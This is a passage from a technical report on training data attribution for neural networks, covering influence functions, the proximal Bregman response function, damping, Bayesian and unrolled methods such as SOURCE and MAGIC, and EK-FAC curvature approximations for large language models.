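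This divergence is the amount by which the loss at $u$ exceeds its straight-line approximation at the old output $u^s$. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(u-y)^2$, it is $\tfrac12(u-u^s)^2$, which doesn't depend on the label $y$. In effect, the network's own old predictions become the labels. The loss must be convex in the outputs so that the divergence is never negative. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, both meet this condition.

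The term with $\epsilon$ adds weight to the example of interest. Setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes the example, as in the original derivation. The final term penalises movement away from the trained parameters, and $\lambda$ is the damping.

As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, this construction guarantees a minimum at $\theta^s$ when $\epsilon=0$. The divergence and the final penalty are both zero there and can't be negative, so it doesn't matter whether training has finished.

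In the example with 1,000 numbers, the PBRF treats the unfinished fit of 3.5 as the target for every number. With negligible damping, deleting one 10 lowers the fit by 0.0065, close to the 0.006 by which the true mean falls. The misleading rise of 0.494 no longer appears.

### From the PBRF to the damped formula

The derivation follows the same steps as before. Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the output on example $i$ with respect to the parameters. At the solution, the gradient of the whole objective is zero:

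$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nJ_i(\theta)^\top\big[\nabla\ell_i(f(x_i,\theta))-\nabla\ell_i(f(x_i,\theta^s))\big]+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)+\lambda(\theta-\theta^s)=0$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$, where $\theta=\theta^s$. The bracket is zero at that point, so any term in which the derivative falls on $J_i$ disappears. The derivative of the bracket itself is $H_iJ_i$, where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. This leaves

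$$(G+\lambda I)\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}+\nabla\ell(z;\theta^s)=0,\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nJ_i^\top H_iJ_i$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Textbooks present $G$ as an approximation to the Hessian that ignores the curvature of the network itself. In the PBRF it is exact, because the terms containing that curvature have cancelled. Solving for the parameter change, applying the chain rule and multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the score for removing $z$:

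$$\tau(z)=\frac1n\,\nabla m(\theta^s)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^s)$$

Researchers commonly use this formula for neural networks. It avoids both problems with the inverse. Each $H_i$ comes from a convex loss, so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. Adding $\lambda$ makes every eigenvalue at least $\lambda$, so the inverse always exists.

Damping changes the quantity that the score estimates. In a direction with curvature $\mu$, the undamped formula multiplies the example's gradient component by $1/\mu$, and the damped formula multiplies it by $1/(\mu+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.001$, damping preserves 99% of the predicted movement in a direction with curvature 0.1 but only 1% where the curvature is 0.00001. The damped score therefore omits most of the predicted movement along flat directions, although retraining could move the parameters a long way along them.

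More damping can therefore improve numerical behaviour while making influence scores agree less with retraining. In Bae and colleagues' experiments on a digit classifier, raising the damping reduced the solver and linearisation errors but widened the proximity gap. Any report of influence scores should include the damping value $\lambda$, since different values define different targets.

### Is the other quantity useful?

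Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with the PBRF and with actual retraining for five networks trained on digits. The estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, −0.28 to 0.51 with warm-start retraining, and −0.55 to 0.45 with cold-start retraining. They were worse at ranking the examples for some networks. For LeNet, a small image classifier, the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52.

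These figures are compatible with the higher correlations with retraining that Basu and colleagues reported. Basu and colleagues chose the training examples with the highest scores, whereas Bae and colleagues deleted examples at random, and most random deletions have little effect. With only twenty deletions per network, a correlation of 0.3 in either direction could also easily arise by chance.

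The high correlations with the PBRF are also less impressive than they sound, because the PBRF is defined so that the influence formula is its exact derivative. Comparing the two can therefore reveal only linearisation and solver errors. The comparison is a good test of an algorithm for computing scores, but it can't show whether the PBRF is worth estimating.

An experiment in the paper's appendix is more informative because it uses real retraining. The researchers continued training each of four small networks twice, once on the full data and once without the example, and subtracted one result from the other to cancel the effect of training for longer. Correlations with the influence estimates then ranged from 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 before this correction. For these networks, much of the apparent failure came from a poorly controlled comparison. The scores partly predicted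 how a trained network responds to losing an example, though the experiment does not address the warm-start gap.

Bae and colleagues also argue that many uses of influence functions don't depend on retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a digit dataset and ranked every example by its influence on its own loss. They found more than 80% of the wrong labels by checking the top 20% of examples, and rankings by the PBRF and by influence functions did about equally well. But they compared these rankings only with checking examples in random order. Wrong labels tend to produce large gradients, so a method can find them without predicting what removing them would do.

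Explaining how a model came to behave as it does is harder. The PBRF describes a small adjustment to a finished model and penalises large changes to that model's predictions. Suppose a document helped trigger a reorganisation of the network early in training, and later documents reinforced it. Removing the document from the PBRF objective would leave the reorganisation in place, so the document's score could be low even if the model would have developed differently without it.

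In their work on large language models, Grosse and colleagues say they expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together) and large-scale rearrangements of a model's representations. They tested their algorithm against the PBRF, but left open how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they were interested in. Other methods address part of this problem by differentiating through the whole training run, or by estimating effects on the distribution of models that different random seeds produce.

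### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled influence functions correct each example's predicted effect for its leverage, which takes hardly any extra computation in logistic regression. The predicted effect of a group is the sum of its examples' corrected effects.

The correction matters most when a model has many parameters relative to its number of training examples. One test used 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features. Ordinary influence functions were accurate only with a strong penalty on large parameters, while the rescaled version was also accurate with a weak one. In another test, Rubinstein and Hopkins shrank a dataset of film reviews. The ordinary scores became steadily less accurate as the number of reviews fell toward the number of features, while the rescaled scores stayed accurate on all but the smallest datasets.

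This also helps explain why summed influence scores usually rank groups correctly while underestimating their effects, which had puzzled Koh and colleagues. When all examples have similar leverage, the ordinary formula shrinks every effect by about the same factor and preserves their order, but the order can change when leverage varies. On a dataset of cats and dogs, ordinary scores put groups in the wrong order, and rescaling corrected it.

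Rubinstein and Hopkins also bound the difference between their sum and a full Newton step for the group. In an idealised linear regression with $n$ examples and $d$ parameters, the difference is relatively small if the group is much smaller than $n/\sqrt d$. With 10,000 examples and 2,500 parameters, that means removing far fewer than 200 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

All of these tests used logistic regression, mostly on features from a fixed network. The method still needs the inverse Hessian. In a full neural network, rescaling would reduce the linearisation error but not the warm-start gap. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error is close to zero for single deletions in most networks but grows sharply with the number of deleted examples, so rescaling might help more with groups.

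### Bayesian influence functions

Bayesian influence functions do without the inverse Hessian. They replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameters, in which a lower training loss makes parameters more probable. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapt the idea to neural networks by keeping the distribution close to the trained parameters:

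$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i;\theta)-\frac\gamma2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2\Big)$$

Give each example's loss a weight $w_i$, equal to one in ordinary training. The derivative of the average measurement with respect to that weight is then a covariance with a minus sign:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[m(\theta)]}{\partial w_i}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell(z_i;\theta),\,m(\theta)\big)$$

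Removing an example lowers its weight from one to zero, so its score in this report's sign convention is the covariance itself. When the measurement is the loss on a query, the score is positive if parameter changes that raise the training example's loss also tend to raise the query's loss.

To estimate the covariance, Kreer and colleagues start at the trained parameters and take many small steps. Each step combines a gradient on a random batch, a pull back towards the starting point, and random noise. After each step, they record the loss on each training example and query under study, then finally compute how these losses vary together. The method works for any differentiable network and can give a separate score for every pair of tokens.

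For the dataset 1, 2, 3 and 10, with $\gamma=0$, the distribution is a bell curve with mean 4 and variance ¼. The covariance score of the 10 for its effect on the fit is −1.5, exactly the ordinary influence estimate. For the loss on a query at 3, the score is −1.47 instead of −1.5, because the covariance also includes some of the curvature of the two losses. Deleting the 10 actually changes the average loss by about +0.04, so −1.47 is only slightly closer than −1.5. A Bayesian influence score is still a derivative, so using it to predict a deletion means extrapolating in a straight line.

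Damping also remains in another form, because near a minimum the leading term of the score is the ordinary formula with $\gamma$ added to the diagonal of the Hessian of the summed loss. The choice of $\gamma$ therefore partly determines what the score measures, and Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous theory for choosing it.

Kreer and colleagues tested the Bayesian scores by retraining an image network with about two million parameters on random subsets of CIFAR-10. On the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the Bayesian scores were about as good as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the inverse curvature matrix. The Bayesian scores did slightly better than EK-FAC when the subsets came from a small pool of images and slightly worse when the pool was large. EK-FAC was about five times faster. Every method's LDS varied considerably between random seeds. Kreer and colleagues also concede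 that influence functions in general may not capture the true effect of individual examples.

The Bayesian method did worse on Pythia-14M, a small language model that Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Even after a wide search for good settings, its LDS was 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for a product of gradients with no curvature correction. They attribute this gap to the difficulty of sampling parameters for language models and expect better samplers to close it.

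The Bayesian method is faster only on larger models. On the largest Pythia models tested, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at scoring 400 training sequences for 18 queries. Much of EK-FAC's time goes into preparing its curvature approximation, which later queries can reuse, so the advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. Retraining models of this size would have taken too much computation, so the researchers compared only the computing resources each method used, and the accuracy of the Bayesian method's scores at this size remains unknown.

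## Can influence be followed through the whole training run?

An influence function computed for a finished network describes how that network would respond to a small change in a training example's weight. It leaves out when the example was used in training and how later training changed its effect. Unrolled differentiation accounts for both by treating the training run as one long calculation and taking the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the example's weight. It works with whatever parameters training reached, so they don't need to be at a minimum of the loss.

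### Following one example forward

Write one step of training as

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta_t}{B}\sum_{i\in\mathcal B_t}w_i\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate (the size of the step), $\mathcal B_t$ is the batch, $B$ is the number of examples in it, and each weight $w_i$ is one in ordinary training. Let $r_t$ be the predicted change in $\theta_t$ from removing the example $z$, which is minus the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to the weight of $z$. Before training starts, $r_0=0$. Differentiating the training step gives

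$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch, and $\delta_t$ is one if the batch contains $z$ and zero otherwise.

The last term is the part of this step's parameter update that is lost if $z$ is missing. The first term is the difference created by earlier steps, after the curvature has changed it. In a moderately curved direction, training moves both versions of the model towards the same low point, so the difference shrinks. The difference persists in flat directions and grows where the curvature is negative. At the end of training, the score is $\tau(z)=\nabla m(\theta_T)^\top r_T$.

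We return to the 1,000 numbers with a mean of 4 and fit them by gradient descent on the full dataset, starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. The fit moves to 2, then 3, then 3.5, where we stop. The table shows how removing a single 10 changes the fit at each step. Because the curvature is 1, each step halves the effect left by earlier steps.

| Step | Fit before the step | Earlier effect, halved | New effect | Total |
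|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.00500 | −0.00500 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.00250 | −0.00400 | −0.00650 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.00325 | −0.00350 | −0.00675 |

Repeating the three steps with the weight of that 10 set to zero does lower the fit by 0.00675. The PBRF, which uses only the final fit of 3.5, gives a drop of 0.0065. If training continued, the total would settle at −0.006, the ordinary influence estimate.

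Running the recursion forward gives the effect of one example on every query, so scoring a whole dataset takes one pass per example. Running it backward gives the effect of every example on one query, which is usually more useful. But a backward pass uses the parameters from every earlier step, in reverse order, and storing them all takes an enormous amount of space.

### SOURCE

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, get round the storage problem with an approximation called SOURCE. As far as they knew, nobody had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and the example's gradient as constant within each, at their averages $\bar H$ and $\bar g$. For a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\bar\eta$, the recursion then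 adds up to

$$\bar r=\frac1n\big(I-e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g$$

Each later segment multiplies this effect by its own $e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}$, which is close to 0 in high-curvature directions and close to 1 in flat ones.

The formula also gives a reason for damping. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, it multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$. At high curvature this is about $1/\sigma$, as in an ordinary influence function. At low curvature it is about $\bar\eta K$, because the example had only $K$ steps to move the parameters. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, in a direction with curvature 0.001, the undamped influence function multiplies the gradient by 1,000 and SOURCE by about 10. A damped influence function with $\lambda=1/(\bar\eta K)=0.1$ also gives about 10. Damping therefore acts roughly like a limit on the length of training,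 and a damped influence function is approximately SOURCE with a single segment.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments in most of their experiments, which takes about six times the computation of an influence function with the same curvature approximation. They tested models with up to 120 million parameters by retraining on random subsets. SOURCE had the highest linear datamodelling score (LDS) on every task, except on a CIFAR-10 classifier when each method's scores were averaged over ten models. All the methods did much worse when only one example was removed.

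SOURCE's advantage was clearest where influence functions are least justified. In one test, training stopped after three passes through the data. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, a simpler method that compares gradients at several checkpoints. Another test trained a model on one dataset and then on a second, and measured how the first dataset affected the final model. Influence functions cannot separate the two stages, whereas SOURCE treats each stage as its own segment and scores only the first.

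SOURCE estimates the effect of removing an example, averaged over training runs with different batches. Bae and colleagues chose the average because the effect in any single run may be "noisy and idiosyncratic". Averaging also makes it possible to run the algorithm without knowing at which steps the model saw the example.

### MAGIC: one run, exactly

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead fixes the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so that the same example weights always produce the same model. The measurement is then an ordinary function of the example weights, and its derivative, the metagradient, can be computed exactly, up to rounding error.

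The calculation starts at the end of the training run and works backwards. Let $s_t$ be the complete state of training after $t$ steps, which consists of the parameters and, for optimisers such as Adam, running averages of past gradients. Let $a_t$ be the derivative of the measurement with respect to $s_t$.

1. Train the model, then compute $a_T$, the gradient of the measurement at the final state.
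2. Go back one step and load the earlier state $s_t$ and its batch.
3. Work out how the weight of each example in the batch affected $s_{t+1}$, multiply by $a_{t+1}$, and add the result to that example's total.
4. Differentiate the same step with respect to $s_t$ to turn $a_{t+1}$ into $a_t$, and repeat until the start of the run.

These totals form the metagradient $g$, which has one entry for each training example. To predict the measurement after removing any set $S$, we subtract the sum of $g_i$ over the examples in $S$ from the original measurement. In this report's sign convention, the score of an example is $-g_i$. A single backward pass through the training run is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset, but the prediction is still a linear approximation.

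Step 2 needs the old states, which can be recomputed because a deterministic run can be repeated exactly from any saved state. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) does this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which splits the run into $k$ segments and saves only the state at the start of each. To go backward through a segment, REPLAY reruns that part of training, saves the starting states of smaller segments, and repeats the process down to single steps. For 1,000 steps with $k=10$, it runs the training about four times in total and stores roughly 30 states instead of 1,000.

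### How accurate MAGIC is, and what it needs

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1% of the images removed, the LDS was 0.96, against 0.25 for the best existing method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those of the two rival methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, were not of the right order of magnitude. The predictions became less accurate as the removed subsets grew towards 20% of the data, as one would expect of a straight-line prediction.

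These results are impressive, but the comparison favours MAGIC. The retrained models use the same random choices as the original, so seed noise can't lower the score. The rival methods mainly estimate how training behaves on average, so they lose points in this test for missing the peculiarities of one run.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, retested MAGIC on ten CIFAR-10 classifiers and four small language models fine-tuned on children's stories. With 1% of the data removed, the average LDS was 0.91 for the classifiers and 0.995 for the language models. With 5% removed, it was 0.78 and 0.996, so how well MAGIC's linear approximation holds as more data is removed depends heavily on the model and task.

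MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the example weights changes the metagradient only slightly. Standard training often isn't smooth, and Engstrom and colleagues found that its metagradients were frequently infinite and generally of little use. They therefore devised a smoothness test that needs only three training runs, one on the original data, one with the data shifted slightly, and one with twice that shift. The test checks whether the parameters keep moving in the same direction. For an image classifier, widening the network, normalising activations before each nonlinear step instead of after it, and scaling down the final output all made training smoother, with a small loss of accuracy.

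Ilyas and Engstrom mention an easier remedy, which is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out the data from those first steps, so they miss any special effect that data seen this early might have.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But their running time stays roughly constant as queries are added, while MAGIC's grows in proportion to the number of queries. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model at $2.75 million. If the ratio held at that size, one query would cost between $8 million and $14 million.

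### Many queries at once

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and Chen and colleagues use this to score many queries with fewer backward walks. A backward walk that starts from a mixture of several queries' gradients returns the same mixture of their scores. With 500 queries and enough compute for only 50 walks, one can therefore measure 50 well-chosen mixtures and estimate each query's scores from them. Each backward walk needs an extra forward pass, which gives the overlap between the new measurement and every query's unknown scores.

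The best mixtures depend on the goal. The MAGE algorithm picks mixtures that keep the total squared error in the scores small, so it gives more weight to queries with large scores. SPELL rescales the queries so that each counts equally, which suits the LDS. The table shows the average LDS over 500 queries with 1% of the data removed.

| Method | Backward walks | CIFAR-10 classifier | Story language model |
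|---|---|---|---|
| 50 queries measured exactly | 50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC on every query | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

A tenth of the computation thus gives a little under two-fifths of MAGIC's accuracy. That may be enough for a rough survey of many outputs. For someone with five important queries, running MAGIC on each is still the better choice.

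### A distribution of models

MAGIC holds the randomness in training fixed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models, which the dataset determines. It defines the influence of an example as the difference between the distributions with and without that example in the dataset.

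The usual choice is the difference between the averages, but this can miss changes in how much the runs vary. Suppose half of the training runs that include a certain example give a loss of 0.2 on a query and the other half give 0.8, while every run without it gives 0.5. Removing the example leaves the average unchanged but eliminates all of the variation between runs. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions of different runs much more spread out. A different example had the largest effect on the average. They also used influence functions to pick handwritten digits whose removal would reduce the variation between runs, and retraining confirmed the reduction.

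To estimate the new distribution without retraining on the smaller dataset, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on the full data and add each model's own predicted change $r_T$ to its parameters. They also regard leave-one-out tests as noisy but not invalid, so poor results must be read differently. A low correlation over a few runs is only weak evidence about whether a method correctly predicts the shift in the distribution.

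### Influence functions as the limit of long training

The same paper gives influence functions a justification that doesn't require a convex loss. If training goes on long enough, the unrolled response $r_t$ approaches

$$H^{+}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)+\text{a component in the flat directions}$$

where $\theta^*$ is the local minimum that the run reaches and $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian where the curvature is nonzero and ignores the flat directions. Dividing by $n$ gives the predicted change from removing the example. (In the recursion above, $r_t$ already includes this factor.) The theorem has several conditions.

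- The run draws its batches independently, and it settles at a local minimum. Near a saddle point, the response grows without limit.
- The learning rates shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The sum of their squares is finite.
- The gradient of the example's loss and the Hessian of the training loss are bounded and change smoothly, and the parameters and the response stay bounded during training.
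- At the minimum, the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions.
- Curvatures at the minima are either exactly zero or at least some fixed distance from zero.
- Close to the minima, gradient descent with very small steps converges quickly enough.

Influence functions omit the part of the parameter change that lies along directions where the loss is flat. This part depends on the history of the run and may never converge. In a regression experiment with a small network, the omission hardly mattered because the measurement was almost insensitive to those directions. The correlation between unrolled and influence-function predictions reached about 0.9 late in training.

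This theorem is a better foundation than convexity, but it connects one derivative to another, and both can mispredict the effect of removing an example. In the earlier model with two parameters and two examples, training ends at $(3,1)$ for any positive weight on example B, so both derivatives approach zero. But if B is removed by setting its weight to exactly zero, a run from $(0,0)$ ends at $(2,2)$. The theorem is also of little use for a language model that stops after one pass through its data, long before it reaches a minimum.

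### When do these methods agree with retraining?

Two studies from 2026 tested how reliable scores that follow the training run are. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of error in approximate unrolling. They measured an example's true effect by leaving it out of a single update and then repeating the rest of the run in the same order.

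The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser. Most unrolling formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, it raised the rank correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73. For Llama 3.2-1B at the lowest learning rate they tried, it raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67.

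Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. At the highest learning rate for Llama, even the corrected method scored only 0.28. For examples used in the last few training steps of small image classifiers, the rankings were nearly perfect at every learning rate. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, which avoids the first problem by differentiating the real optimiser but is still a straight-line approximation.

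In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on models learning a new skill. They trained language models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, single-operation facts, verbal instructions and code. The training data included problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying. The test consisted of 200 problems of this missing type, and the larger model eventually solved them all.

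Attribution over the full run failed. The running derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step going backwards through the smaller model's 30,518 steps. This compounds to a factor of more than $10^{52}$, but the largest value an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number can hold is about $10^{38}$, so nearly 45% of the scores came out infinite or undefined. Limiting the derivative's size made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

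Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of the larger model, trained for 100 more steps on new data, and scored only those data. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows, while a simple comparison of gradients at the starting checkpoint reached at most 0.21. In one series of tests on the smaller model, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Batch size also made a large difference, and the experiments can't fully separate its effect from that of the number of steps.

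MAGIC's near-perfect results came from a classifier with smoothed training and from fine-tuning runs, so these failures don't contradict them. But the failures do show that MAGIC's output can't be trusted when it is applied to ordinary pretraining. Lee and colleagues found no settings that both let the model learn arithmetic and gave stable scores for the full run.

### Influence changes during training

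The arithmetic experiment also gives evidence about timing. The next table shows how common three types of data were among the 5% of blocks (512-token passages) with the most helpful scores, relative to their share of the window's data. Chance would give a value of 1.

| Test problems solved at the start of the window | Worked examples | Single-operation facts | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 2.83 | 2.13 | 0.22 |
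| 17 of 200 | 2.64 | 2.14 | 0.16 |
| 89 of 200 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 0.21 |
| 174 of 200 | 1.44 | 1.63 | 0.77 |

Worked examples stood out most before the skill appeared, and single-operation facts stood out most while it was forming. Once the model could solve most of the problems, all three types moved closer to their share of the data. The most harmful 5% had almost the same make-up, so these types of data both helped and harmed the model strongly. Worked examples also share the test's format, which may explain part of their influence.

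The size of the effects changed too. Between the first window and the last, the typical change in loss from removing 1% of the data fell by a factor of 44. The loss itself fell by a factor of about 600, so by the end, removing data had a larger effect relative to the remaining loss.

Each window used new blocks, so these results show that the influence of a type of data changed, but they don't follow any single document through training. An influence function computed only at the final checkpoint would miss this change.

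### One model, or the average over runs?

The choice between SOURCE's target and MAGIC's depends partly on which question is worth answering. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that people often want to know about a specific model, and that the single-model problem is also more general. Repeating a perfect single-model method over many seeds would give a perfect method for the average, but the average alone can't show what happened in any one run.

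That averaging could take many runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in training runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rankings correlated at between −0.01 and 0.09. Suppose the true correlation between seeds is 0.05, and each run's scores consist of a shared part plus independent noise. It would then take about 80 runs, each with its own backward walk, for the average to correlate at 0.9 with the shared part. Most of a block's score in a single run is specific to that run, even when retraining confirms the score almost exactly.

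Fixing the seed doesn't make the single-model question entirely precise either. In the example with 1,000 numbers, removing the number 10 lowered the fit by 0.00675 when the training program still divided by 1,000. If the program divides by the 999 remaining numbers instead, the fit falls by only 0.0053. Either calculation is a reasonable reading of "the same run without this example", and a score is accurate only for the one it assumes.

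Someone investigating a deployed model still needs to know how the data influenced the run that produced it. A developer choosing data for the next model would do better to compare types of data than to rely on any single block's score, because worked examples and single-operation facts stood out across seeds and settings in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

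## How are influence scores computed for models with billions of parameters?

The damped influence formula for a neural network is

$$\tau(z)=\frac1n\,\nabla m(\theta^s)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^s)$$

Two parts of the influence calculation take a lot of computation for a large model. One is multiplying by the inverse of the curvature matrix $G$, which would have $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters. The other is computing the gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta^s)$, which takes a forward and a backward pass through the model for every candidate training example, so scoring a whole corpus takes about as much computation as training on it once.

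As with the original formula, we apply the inverse only once per query, to get $v=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla m(\theta^s)$, and then reuse $v$ for every candidate.

### Applying the inverse curvature

Koh and Liang computed $v$ with an iterative algorithm called LiSSA, which never builds $G$ or its inverse. It depends on the fact that multiplying $G$ by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, even though $G$ itself is too large to store. With $u$ for the query's gradient, LiSSA starts from $r_0=u$ and repeats

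$$r_j=u+\big(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\big)r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from a random batch and $\alpha$ is a small constant. Once $r$ stops changing, the equation reduces to $\alpha(G+\lambda I)r=u$, so $\alpha r$ is the answer.

LiSSA converges slowly in directions where the loss has little curvature. In a direction with curvature $\mu$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1-\alpha(\mu+\lambda)$. If $\alpha(\mu+\lambda)$ is 0.001, reducing the error to 1% takes about 4,600 steps, and the whole calculation must be repeated for each new query.

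Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, replaces $G$ with a matrix that is easy to invert. It first treats the network's layers as independent by setting to zero every entry of $G$ that links parameters in different layers. This leaves one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately.

The blocks are still too large, so K-FAC makes a further assumption. A layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce outputs $s=Wa$. For a single token, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $g\,a^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the outputs. The layer's curvature block averages products of this gradient's entries over the data. K-FAC assumes that the activations are statistically independent of the output gradients, so it can average the two separately:

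$$G_{\text{layer}}=\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big]\approx\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[gg^\top\big]=A\otimes S$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. The inverse of $A\otimes S$ is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$. If $V$ is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged in the same shape as $W$, applying the inverse gives $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

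A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Its full curvature block has about 280 trillion entries and would fill 1.1 petabytes at four bytes per entry. $A$ and $S$ together have about 34 million entries and fit in 134 megabytes. The computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so K-FAC reduces it by a factor of about 34 billion.

K-FAC's independence assumption can be badly wrong. In a layer with a single weight, if half the tokens have $a=2$ and $g=0$ and the other half have $a=0$ and $g=2$, the true curvature, which is the average of $a^2g^2$, is zero. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $g^2$ and gets 4. If the large activations and large gradients fell on the same tokens, the true value would be 8, but K-FAC would still give 4.

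Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, fixes this mistake. The eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ define a set of directions for the layer's parameters. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be a product of two eigenvalues, one from $A$ and one from $S$. EK-FAC keeps these directions but sets the curvature along each one to the average squared gradient in that direction, measured from the data. For the single weight above, it gives the correct values of 0 and 8. EK-FAC doesn't correct the directions, so it misses any curvature that links one direction to another.

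For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, EK-FAC stores about 50 million numbers, three times the layer's number of weights. The ratio rises to 5.25 for the many transformer layers that are four times as wide on one side as on the other. Damping then only requires adding $\lambda$ to each measured curvature.

### The 2023 validation

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Before that, the largest models with influence scores were image models with 300 million parameters.

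"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checked the accuracy of its EK-FAC influence scores only on several small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters. For each query, it compared the scores for 500 training examples with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), not with retraining. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster across several queries. Both were more accurate than a plain inner product of gradients, which leaves out the curvature. The calculation omitted the attention layers at every model size, and for the largest models it split each layer's curvature into smaller blocks to save memory. The paper showed that the calculation was feasible for a model with 52 billion parameters, but did not test its accuracy at that size.

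Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, timed LiSSA and EK-FAC on a tiny transformer with about 1.6 million parameters. LiSSA took 75 minutes to score 500 candidates for one query. EK-FAC took 70 minutes to set up and then under four seconds per query. EK-FAC also agreed better with a slower iterative solver used as the reference, with a rank correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.52 for LiSSA. Leaving out the attention layers, as Grosse and colleagues did, lowered EK-FAC's correlation to 0.52.

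### Taking a gradient for every candidate

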